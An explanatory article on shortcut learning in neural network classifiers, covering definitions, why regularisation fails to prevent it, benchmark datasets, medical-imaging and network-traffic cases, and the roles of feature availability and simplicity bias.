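# Shortcut learning in neural network classifiers: why regularisation does not prevent it and how to detect it

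## What is a shortcut, and how does it differ from ordinary overfitting?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, to one of a fixed set of classes, using a rule learned from labelled examples. The examples in one class usually differ from those in another in more ways than the one that matters. Shortcut learning is a common fault in which the learned rule relies on one of the other differences. The classifier then does well in the usual tests but fails on data where that difference is missing or reversed.

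Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network on pictures that each contained a star or a moon. The network had three fully connected layers, so every pixel had its own weights. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the layout changed, its performance dropped to random guessing, because it had learned where each shape appeared but nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

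A person would sort these pictures by shape, but nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended rule. Location also classifies every training picture correctly, as does the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the location shortcut. The rule a network learns therefore depends on its design as well as on the data.

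The construct is the property that a classifier is meant to detect, here being a star or a moon. A core feature is an input property, such as shape, that indicates the construct and keeps doing so in new settings. A shortcut is an input property that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the construct and can stop predicting the label elsewhere. Many papers call a shortcut a "spurious feature".

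### Four nested sets of rules

To place shortcuts among the other things that can go wrong, Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible decision rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

1. All decision rules, most of them useless. One such rule outputs "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel, which fails because moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that give the right label on the training data. A rule that stores every training picture with its label, and guesses on anything else, gets this far.
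3. Rules that also give the right label on a same-distribution test set, meaning held-out examples drawn in the same way as the training data. Location, white-pixel count and shape all belong here.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working on a shifted test set, where the link between shortcut and label has changed or gone. Only shape is left.

A rule overfits when it fits the training data but fails on a test set from the same distribution. The stored-pictures rule overfits, so testing it on held-out pictures exposes it. The location rule passes that test because the held-out pictures come from the same pool as the training pictures. Their stars sit in the same corners, so a rule based on corners classifies them correctly. As long as every test picture comes from that pool, no score can distinguish the location rule from the shape rule. Test pictures must vary the size of the shapes to expose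 the pixel-counting rule, and their position to expose the location rule.

This is a serious limitation of ordinary validation, in which developers compare candidate models on held-out data and keep the best. If two models tie, their validation scores give developers no reason to prefer the one that uses the core feature. Collecting more data from the same source does not help either, because the new pictures have the same layout. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities. They describe a shortcut as a failure to generalise *in the intended direction*. The network with the location rule generalised quite well to every picture that had a shape in the expected corner.

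A popular name for reliance on shortcuts is "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. A commission of thirteen investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether it mattered if Hans could see the questioner. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been watching for the small changes in posture and expression that people unknowingly make as the taps reach the right number. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces how the term passed from this story into machine learning. Pfungst's method is also still used; he found the shortcut by removing the cue, after asking more sums had failed to reveal it.

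### How training works, and what regularisation was for

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them, to turn an input into a score for each class. Training chooses the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how bad the network's outputs are. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.69 when that probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times, normally using a small random batch of examples each time. Minimising the average loss over the training examples in this way is called standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

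For two classes and a simple linear model, one can write the whole objective on a line. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use the standard form:

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + λ‖w‖²

Here n is the number of examples and mᵢ is the margin of example i, which is the classifier's score multiplied by the true label (+1 or −1). The margin is positive when the answer is correct. The first term is the cross-entropy, which shrinks as the margins grow. The second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, with strength λ. The construct appears in neither term. Any feature that produces large positive margins lowers the first term, and the second depends only on how large the weights must be to produce those margins.

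That second term is the ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, the most familiar kind of regularisation. Regularisation is anything in training that favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Early stopping is also a form of regularisation. It ends training after a small number of passes through the data, before the network has fitted every example. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, so that the output cannot depend on only a few of them.

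Regularisation is needed because the networks are so large. A network is overparameterised when it has more than enough weights to fit every training example exactly, including mislabelled and highly unusual ones. Such a network can easily overfit, though large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new examples on average. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) says that regularisation is classically used to control the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new examples and the loss on the training examples. Regularisation does this by limiting the network's capacity to fit chance features of the training sample.

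The location rule gives the right answer on the training pictures and on new ones from the same pool, so its generalisation gap is close to zero. Regularisation was designed to reduce that gap, and here there is little left to reduce. A penalty on the weights still favours some rules over others. It might favour shape, or it might favour location even more strongly, but its original purpose gives no reason to expect either.

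In the stars and moons example, the shortcut is never wrong on the training pictures. Real datasets usually contain some examples on which the shortcut points to the wrong class. These form the conflict group, and q is their share of the training data. When q is small but not zero, a large network can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions one by one. Overfitting and shortcut learning then occur in the same network. Sagawa and colleagues found this pattern in standard networks, whose generalisation gap was small on average but large for the worst group. Regularisation can limit the memorising, but the network may then either use the core feature or just get the exceptions wrong.

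### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Much of the evidence on this comes from three datasets, which Sagawa and colleagues set up in the same way. Each example has a label and a known shortcut value, and each combination of the two is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
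| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 4,795 images | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 162,770 images | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation words | 206,175 sentence pairs | 1,521 entailments with negation |

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of each kind of bird on its matching background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, so q is 5%. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of any test set drawn in the same way, but its worst-group accuracy would be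 zero. To measure accuracy on the rare groups properly, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets, an option that developers with ordinary data do not have.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and its shortcut occurs naturally. *Mind the GAP* lists 71,629 women and 66,874 men without blond hair, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. About 98% of the men are not blond, so being a man strongly predicts hair colour. Being a woman is much less informative, since three in four women are not blond either. The errors of interest are therefore those on blond men, and a single value of q describes CelebA less well than it describes Waterbirds.

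MultiNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and the ones meant to contradict a premise contain a disproportionate number of negation words. Sagawa and colleagues count a hypothesis as negated if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Combining the presence or absence of negation with the three labels gives six groups. They split the data themselves, using half for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing, to have enough examples of the rare groups to measure.

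CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI are not equally good evidence about shortcuts. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) examined how much of each dataset's difficulty comes from the shortcut. They trained one network in the standard way and another with extra weight on the small groups, then compared how probable each made the correct labels in the worst test group. Their measure, K, is the logarithm of the ratio of the second network's probability to the first's, so it is high when discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.15 for MultiNLI. Negation words do not seem to be the main reason MultiNLI's worst group is hard, so a result that appears only on MultiNLI is somewhat suspect as evidence about shortcuts.

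### Two hard cases for the definition

To count as a shortcut, a cue must lie outside the construct and be able to stop predicting the label. The stars and moons example is uncontroversial because it meets both conditions, but the literature has not settled what to call a cue that meets only one. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition, and lists rival ones based on causation and on robustness. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. Failure to generalise came up in 126 papers, irrelevance to the task in 104, harmfulness in 80 and unlikeness to human judgement in 53, with some papers giving several reasons. Only 12 used a causal definition, although "spurious"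 means "non-causal" in statistics.

The first case is a cue that is not part of the construct but holds wherever the classifier will be used. Bell and Wang give the example of tide height and night-time brightness, which both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but brightness predicts the tides fairly well, and the relation is stable. Similarly, a bird classifier might only ever process images from a few fixed cameras, where every waterbird appears against water and no landbird does. Is the background a shortcut there?

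*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* would classify the background as spurious, because it defines a spurious correlation by relevance to the intended task, which was to recognise the bird. The survey notes that if the task were to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features spurious. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) implies that the background is not spurious here. It defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the label, beyond what the core feature gives, during training but not in deployment, and at these cameras the background would still be informative.

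The definition used here says a cue "can stop predicting it elsewhere", so it depends on what counts as elsewhere, which seems right. As Bell and Wang argue, no rule generalises to every conceivable distribution, so a complaint that a cue fails to generalise is incomplete unless it specifies the settings. Within the fixed cameras, the background does no damage, but one can claim only that the classifier labels birds correctly at these sites, which is less than saying that it recognises waterbirds. People also use classifiers in new settings. The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues cite did well on scans from the hospitals it had trained on and surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones.

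The other awkward case is a cue that a Bayes-optimal predictor would use. Such a predictor makes the best possible use of all the information in the input, given the distribution that the data come from. If a Waterbirds image is so blurred that the bird could be anything, but there is water behind it, the best guess is "waterbird". In the training data, 1,057 of the 1,241 birds on water are waterbirds, so that guess is right 85% of the time, and it would be unreasonable to call it a mistake. In the official test set, however, the background is no longer correlated with the type of bird. Only 642 of the 2,897 birds on water are waterbirds, so the same guess is right 22% of the time.

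Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, define shortcut bias as a trained network's reliance on a shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it, so a network that relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics justify has a bias of zero. They measure reliance by how far a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut as opposed to the core feature, using artificial data with one of each, for which they can compute the optimal classifier.

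That is a good way to study networks, but a bias of zero does not make a classifier safe to use, as the blurred bird shows. A different network or training method might correct reliance beyond the optimum, because that fault lies in the learning. But if the reliance is optimal and the cue later fails, the fault lies in the data, and a better learner trained on the same data will still rely on the cue. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between the amount of spurious correlation that a model learns and its test loss, which implies that using the shortcut can even improve performance on test data from the training distribution.

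## Where do unintended differences between classes come from?

Most shortcuts get into a dataset while people are putting it together. The examples of one class may come from a different place or machine than those of another, or the people who write the labels may have their own habits. Some things occur together in the world, as cows and grass do. Doctors, patients and researchers also influence which cases enter each class, and software then processes the files. These causes overlap, and the best-documented cases involve several.

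### Different places and different machines

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a group of hospitals in Indiana. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. They trained the main network on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays together, then tested it on the Indiana X-rays to see how it performed on images from unfamiliar hospitals.

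The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from its two training hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from instead of the disease. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One cue was a small metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token was not essential, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in how hospitals take, process or compress their images may explain this.

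The hospital alone predicts pneumonia well in the pooled data, where Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and NIH supplied 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia. A rule could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai image one score and every NIH image a lower one. Given a random positive case and a random negative case, it would rank them correctly 73% of the time and tie 25% of the time, when both come from the same hospital. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test set.

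The pooled network's score of 0.931 was therefore high largely because the test mixed its two training hospitals. When tested on each hospital separately, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, so its 0.815 in Indiana was no worse than its score at either one.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut did harm. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

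| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did at the training hospitals and, in general, the worse it did in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, with overlapping confidence intervals. But the pattern appears whichever training hospital has more pneumonia, which makes chance a less likely explanation. All these networks had a weight penalty, and training stopped when the loss stopped improving on validation data from the same hospitals as the training data.

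Some COVID-19 datasets were a more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a dataset the same way several prominent studies had. Their 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other online images, while all 112,120 negative ones came from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicts the label on every training example, so q is zero. DeGrave et al. also built a second dataset that seemed safer because its positives and negatives came from the same region of Spain.

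They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), a thesis that includes a later version of this work, reports that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. Both networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, so using a single region had not solved the problem. Nine other network designs showed a similar drop.

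Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had a much smaller effect. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive ones, multiplied the odds by about 700. These results come from single images, so they show that the network could use such cues but not how much the cues mattered on average.

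### Labels and the habits behind them

Differences in labelling, rather than in patients, may explain part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2%. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues used software to turn radiologists' written reports into labels, and it recorded pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility. The NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. X-rays of identical lungs could therefore get different labels at different hospitals, and a network that recognises the hospital can predict which standard applies. Radiologists also differ in how readily they mention a possible diagnosis. Zech and colleagues could not separate the effect of labelling from that of sicker patients, a distinction that strongly affects whether the hospital is a fair clue.

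The negation words in MultiNLI come from a similar habit among crowd workers.

Inconsistent labels can also make a classifier look as if it relies on a shortcut when it doesn't. An X-ray that appears in a scientific paper about COVID-19 probably shows visible signs of the disease. In the Spanish data, the positive labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected people have normal-looking lungs. A network that had learned the real signs would miss those patients and score lower at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The score still dropped, so the difference in labelling does not explain the drop.

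### Things that occur together

Cows usually stand on grass, so a representative sample of cow photographs will mostly show them on grass, even if the photographer and the labeller make no mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. The link between gender and hair colour in CelebA arises in the same way.

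In medicine, a treatment can accompany the disease just as reliably. Pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a chest tube to let it out. Many X-rays labelled with pneumothorax therefore show the tube. According to DeGrave, researchers compared results across subgroups of patients and found that classifiers relied on it. The patients who most need the classifier have not been diagnosed yet, so they have no tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier relying on the tube could miss them in an emergency department. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists the chest tube among the documented shortcuts in medical imaging, along with a hip-fracture dataset in which the scanner's identity predicted the label perfectly.

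Some diseases also tend to occur together. *RoentMod* (2026) describes an image generator that adds a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. In tests on existing classifiers, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. The classifiers may have learned that certain diseases tend to appear in the same patient. But the generator may instead have added faint signs of the second disease, or the two diseases may look alike, so this evidence is weaker than an experiment on real patients would be.

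### Who ends up in each class

Training and using a classifier at a single hospital does not remove the problem, because doctors decide where patients go and which scan they get. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Pneumonia labels appeared on 41.1% of the portable X-rays from inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

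Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell images from the two departments apart, and it correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. The departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with light and dark reversed. The researchers discovered this only by looking through the images by hand. They showed that the department was easy to detect and carried information about the label, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

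A doctor's suspicion of skin cancer can leave a visible mark, because surgeons often draw on the skin around a lesion they plan to remove, and they are more likely to remove one that looks dangerous. DeGrave describes a skin-cancer classifier, approved for sale in Europe, that relied partly on purple surgical ink. Researchers discovered this by comparing its outputs on the same lesions before and after someone marked the skin, so any change had to come from the ink or from how the picture was taken. A classifier like this can raise a false alarm over a harmless marked mole. On marked lesions, it is also less useful than it seems, because a doctor has already judged them worth attention.

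Some differences arise because people sort themselves into classes. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, using data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running American study of arthritis. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes the refried beans network's accuracy as moderate. Knee X-rays contain no plausible core feature for either task, so all of that accuracy presumably came from shortcuts, and the network had no real skill that testing at a new hospital could reveal or degrade.

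People with different diets can differ in many other ways, including where they live and therefore which clinic takes their X-ray. The networks could detect differences in equipment and clinical site and, Healthcare in Europe reports, the year of the X-ray. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t* adds that attempts to remove these influences had little success, because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead. Deleting one known cue, such as the metal token, may therefore not fix a classifier.

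### Preprocessing and leakage

A difference can also arise after collection, when people resize, compress or rescale the files. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one image property, such as sharpness. If the sharpness network can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, sharpness is available as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the study didn't test for. One of them was BIMCV, and DeGrave and colleagues had taken the positive X-rays for their Spanish dataset from a BIMCV collection.

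Leakage is a more direct fault, in which the input contains something that gives away the label. It is a particular danger when classifying encrypted network traffic by the application or kind of activity that produced it. Encryption hides the contents, so a classifier depends heavily on packet headers and timing. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each header field was associated with the label across 19 public datasets. IP addresses and port numbers were consistently among the most strongly associated fields. Researchers often use these same fields to label the traffic.

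Wang and colleagues then hid various fields and measured accuracy again on six of the datasets. On one of these, ISCXVPN2016, which has 13 classes of traffic, a pretrained network called NetMamba was 88.5% accurate with all fields available. Its accuracy fell to 83.1% when they replaced addresses and ports with zeros, and to 78.2% when they used random values instead. Random values add noise as well as removing the cue, so the smaller drop is probably the better estimate of how much the fields contributed.

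Results differed on other datasets. On a mixture of malicious and harmless traffic, randomising addresses and ports lowered NetMamba's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On data from the Surfshark VPN service, randomising the numbers that keep packets in order cut NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.3%, while a simple decision tree lost only about one point. The same field can therefore be an important shortcut for one model and almost irrelevant to another. All of these tests used traffic from the original datasets, so they measure reliance on the fields, not how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a new network.

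Preprocessing meant to remove a cue can leave some of it behind. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* examines models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. (The models predict a probability of winning instead of a class, but the fault is the same.) Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so how much better one solution is than another does not affect them. The models' input features still depended on those amounts, even though the researchers had taken the standard precaution of rescaling all values to lie between 0 and 1.

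The researchers tested the model by stretching the scale unevenly while keeping every solution in the same order. The algorithms behaved as before, so the correct predictions did not change. But the model's R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A second model, limited to features that the stretching could not affect, scored 0.45 both times. A third, with features computed from ranks, scored 0.66 both times. A developer choosing by the ordinary test would have picked the first model, which was the worst of the three after the stretching.

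### Why a larger dataset keeps the same difference

The cross-entropy term in training is an average over examples, so as a dataset grows, it approaches a value determined by how people collect the data. Collecting more data in the same way reduces the influence of accidents, such as a small sample in which all the cows happen to be brown, but does not weaken an association that the collection process produces every time.

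If the two-hospital dataset had ten times as many X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai, with the same rates of pneumonia, Mount Sinai would still supply 91% of the positive cases. The rule that uses only the hospital would still score about 0.86. The conflict group would be ten times larger, but so would every other group, so q would not change.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that adding data does not necessarily help with medical images. Adding a second source can even create a shortcut. If every training image comes from Mount Sinai, a network gains nothing from recognising the hospital. The hospital became a useful cue only when Zech and colleagues pooled images from two hospitals with different rates of disease.

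More data can still help a network learn the core feature. The network trained on the full pooled data had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, while the one trained on the much smaller balanced set had an AUC of 0.732. The balanced set's advantage was a more reliable test score. Its network's AUC at the training hospitals was 0.739, almost the same as in Indiana, whereas the full-data network's AUC at those hospitals overstated how well it would do in Indiana.

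### How common is it in medicine?

Recent medical studies show that the problem is widespread but don't measure how often it occurs. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 on methods for finding and fixing shortcuts. The number of such papers reflects researchers' interest more than the share of classifiers affected. DeGrave and colleagues identified six COVID-19 studies with badly confounded data, but this doesn't show how common the fault is because they were looking for it.

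A real estimate would be hard to make because no single test catches every shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (2025) masked different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays but no sign of them in glaucoma detection. *Mask of Truth* warns that shortcuts can be better hidden in glaucoma detection. A network may use the right part of the eye but the wrong feature within it, so a survey based only on masking and accuracy would miss some cases.

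### When the cue is legitimate evidence

Some of these cues are arguably good evidence. If a third of the X-rays at one hospital show pneumonia and almost none do at another, a sensible doctor would take that into account. In Zech and colleagues' data, the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the lungs are about 43 times higher at Mount Sinai than at NIH. A classifier that didn't use this difference would make worse predictions at those two hospitals.

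The reply is sound if the difference comes from the patients and will persist where people use the classifier. Part of Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate probably meets the first condition, since many of its patients were too ill to leave the ward. The part that comes from looser labelling does not, because it reflects what the software counted as pneumonia. Neither part helps in Indiana, where all the X-rays came from outpatients and the network had no examples to learn the local rate from.

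In network traffic, an encrypted connection often begins by sending the server's name in readable form. Wang and colleagues accept this name as valid evidence for identifying an application, but consider it fragile for detecting malware, which changes its behaviour to avoid detection. They also accept that addresses may be useful in a controlled industrial network where addresses rarely change.

Even a link that holds across hospitals may not help with diagnosis. Chest tubes accompany pneumothorax everywhere, so a classifier that detects them might do well at a new hospital. It would still be of little use for diagnosis, because doctors insert the tube after they have diagnosed the condition. DeGrave and colleagues raise a related problem for COVID-19. Their networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is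 linked to infection in both places, some of the networks' accuracy on an external test may come from that link rather than from signs of disease in the lungs.

A cue that passes these tests can still mislead people who don't know the classifier uses it. A doctor on a ward with many pneumonia patients already knows that the disease is common there. If the classifier has raised its score for the same reason, the doctor may unknowingly count that evidence twice. It is safer to enter the local rate of disease as a separate number, which staff can see and update when the mix of patients changes.

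## Why does a network prefer the shortcut when a better feature is present?

In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the label in 95% of the images. The bird predicts the label more reliably, so a network would rely mainly on the bird if training selected features only by how often they matched the label. Hermann and colleagues tested this on images sampled from Waterbirds, keeping the bird's match with the label at 99% and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy dropped sharply on birds in front of the wrong background, while an optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The background's influence must therefore come partly from something other than how well it predicts the label.

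### Predictivity and availability

Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. The two are hard to vary separately in photographs, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data.

Each artificial example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ when the label is +1 and on −μ when it is −1. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which the sign of its number matches the label. The core feature has a μ of 1.28, which gives a predictivity of 90%, and the shortcut's predictivity is the same or lower.

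The network's input is a list of 100 values that mixes the two numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in the 100-dimensional space, and α_s and α_c are amplifications. The ratio α_s/α_c sets how available the shortcut is compared with the core feature. Multiplying a feature by 64 adds no information about the label, since a classifier can cancel the change with a weight 64 times smaller. The optimal classifier relies on the shortcut as much as before, so any change in a trained network's reliance must come from how it learns.

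The shortcut bias measures that change as the trained network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's. To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues run 900 evenly spaced combinations of z_s and z_c through the classifier and compare its decisions with the sign of each. Reliance ranges from −1 for a classifier that follows only the core feature to +1 for one that follows only the shortcut.

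When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on this shortcut feature even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues illustrate this by drawing a trained network's decision boundary beside the optimal one. The network's bias towards the shortcut is 0.53, which is large on a scale from −1 to +1.

The network's architecture also affects the bias. With an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut that was right 85% of the time, the bias grew as the researchers added layers. In another test, with a ratio of 32 and both features right 90% of the time, networks with nonlinear hidden units had a larger bias than an otherwise identical network with linear ones. Linear models stayed relatively close to the optimum throughout.

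Size in an image has a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues drew images with a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on them. The network relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less predictive of the two. In photographs, the background usually fills more of the image than the object does. In Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on the conflict images.

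A theoretical explanation uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a function that describes how a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the NTK barely changes during training, which makes the mathematics manageable. Hermann and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer of linear units, amplifying a feature does not make the network prefer it. But a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ.

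A feature that is right 60% of the time has a μ of 0.25, about a fifth of the 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time. By this rule, a 60% shortcut outweighs a 90% core feature once it is amplified more than about five times as much. The theorem predicts which feature the network prefers but gives little indication of how strongly. It also relies on several approximations, including very little variation within each class.

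### Simplicity bias

Researchers already knew that networks could ignore a good feature, and *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gave an extreme demonstration. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to produce simple rules even when more complex ones fit the data as well or better. People had mostly regarded it as a benefit, because a simple rule is less likely to overfit.

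Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by how many cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature. If all positive examples have high values on one coordinate and all negative examples have low ones, a single cut is enough. In their complex features, the classes alternate in five or seven bands along the coordinate, so a classifier needs four or six cuts. Their main dataset had one simple coordinate and 49 complex ones, and each coordinate alone was enough to classify every example correctly.

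To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Shuffling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0. (Their AUC is the area under a precision-recall curve, unlike Zech and colleagues' measure, but guessing also scores 0.5 on it when the classes are equal in size.) The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple feature. The networks could use the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was missing.

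They found the same thing with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these perfectly by the digit, and shuffling the photographs made no difference. Yet one of them, GoogLeNet, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In these tests the simple feature was always right, so a network lost no accuracy on the original data by ignoring the others. Shah and colleagues therefore added noise to the simple feature until it could be right only 95% of the time, and left the complex features perfect. Fully connected networks still used only the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95% when 100% was possible. This happened even though the researchers had searched for the best learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.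 Averaging several networks did not help, because they all ignored the same features.

In this case, the shortcut lowers accuracy even on a test set from the same distribution, so ordinary validation could in principle reveal the problem. But a developer who sees 95% accuracy has no way of knowing that 100% was possible.

Later work has largely confirmed the preference but suggests that it is not always so complete. Shah and colleagues used features that were independent coordinates and differed sharply in difficulty. In Hermann and colleagues' data, networks rely on the shortcut to varying degrees. In other experiments, networks move from the simple feature to the complex one with more training or data.

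### How fitting one feature slows the learning of another

With cross-entropy loss, learning the easy feature weakens the signal for learning other features, so its head start can hold back learning of the better one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) studied this effect under the name gradient starvation. Hermann and colleagues summarise that work as an analysis of cases in which minimising cross-entropy captures only some of the predictive features.

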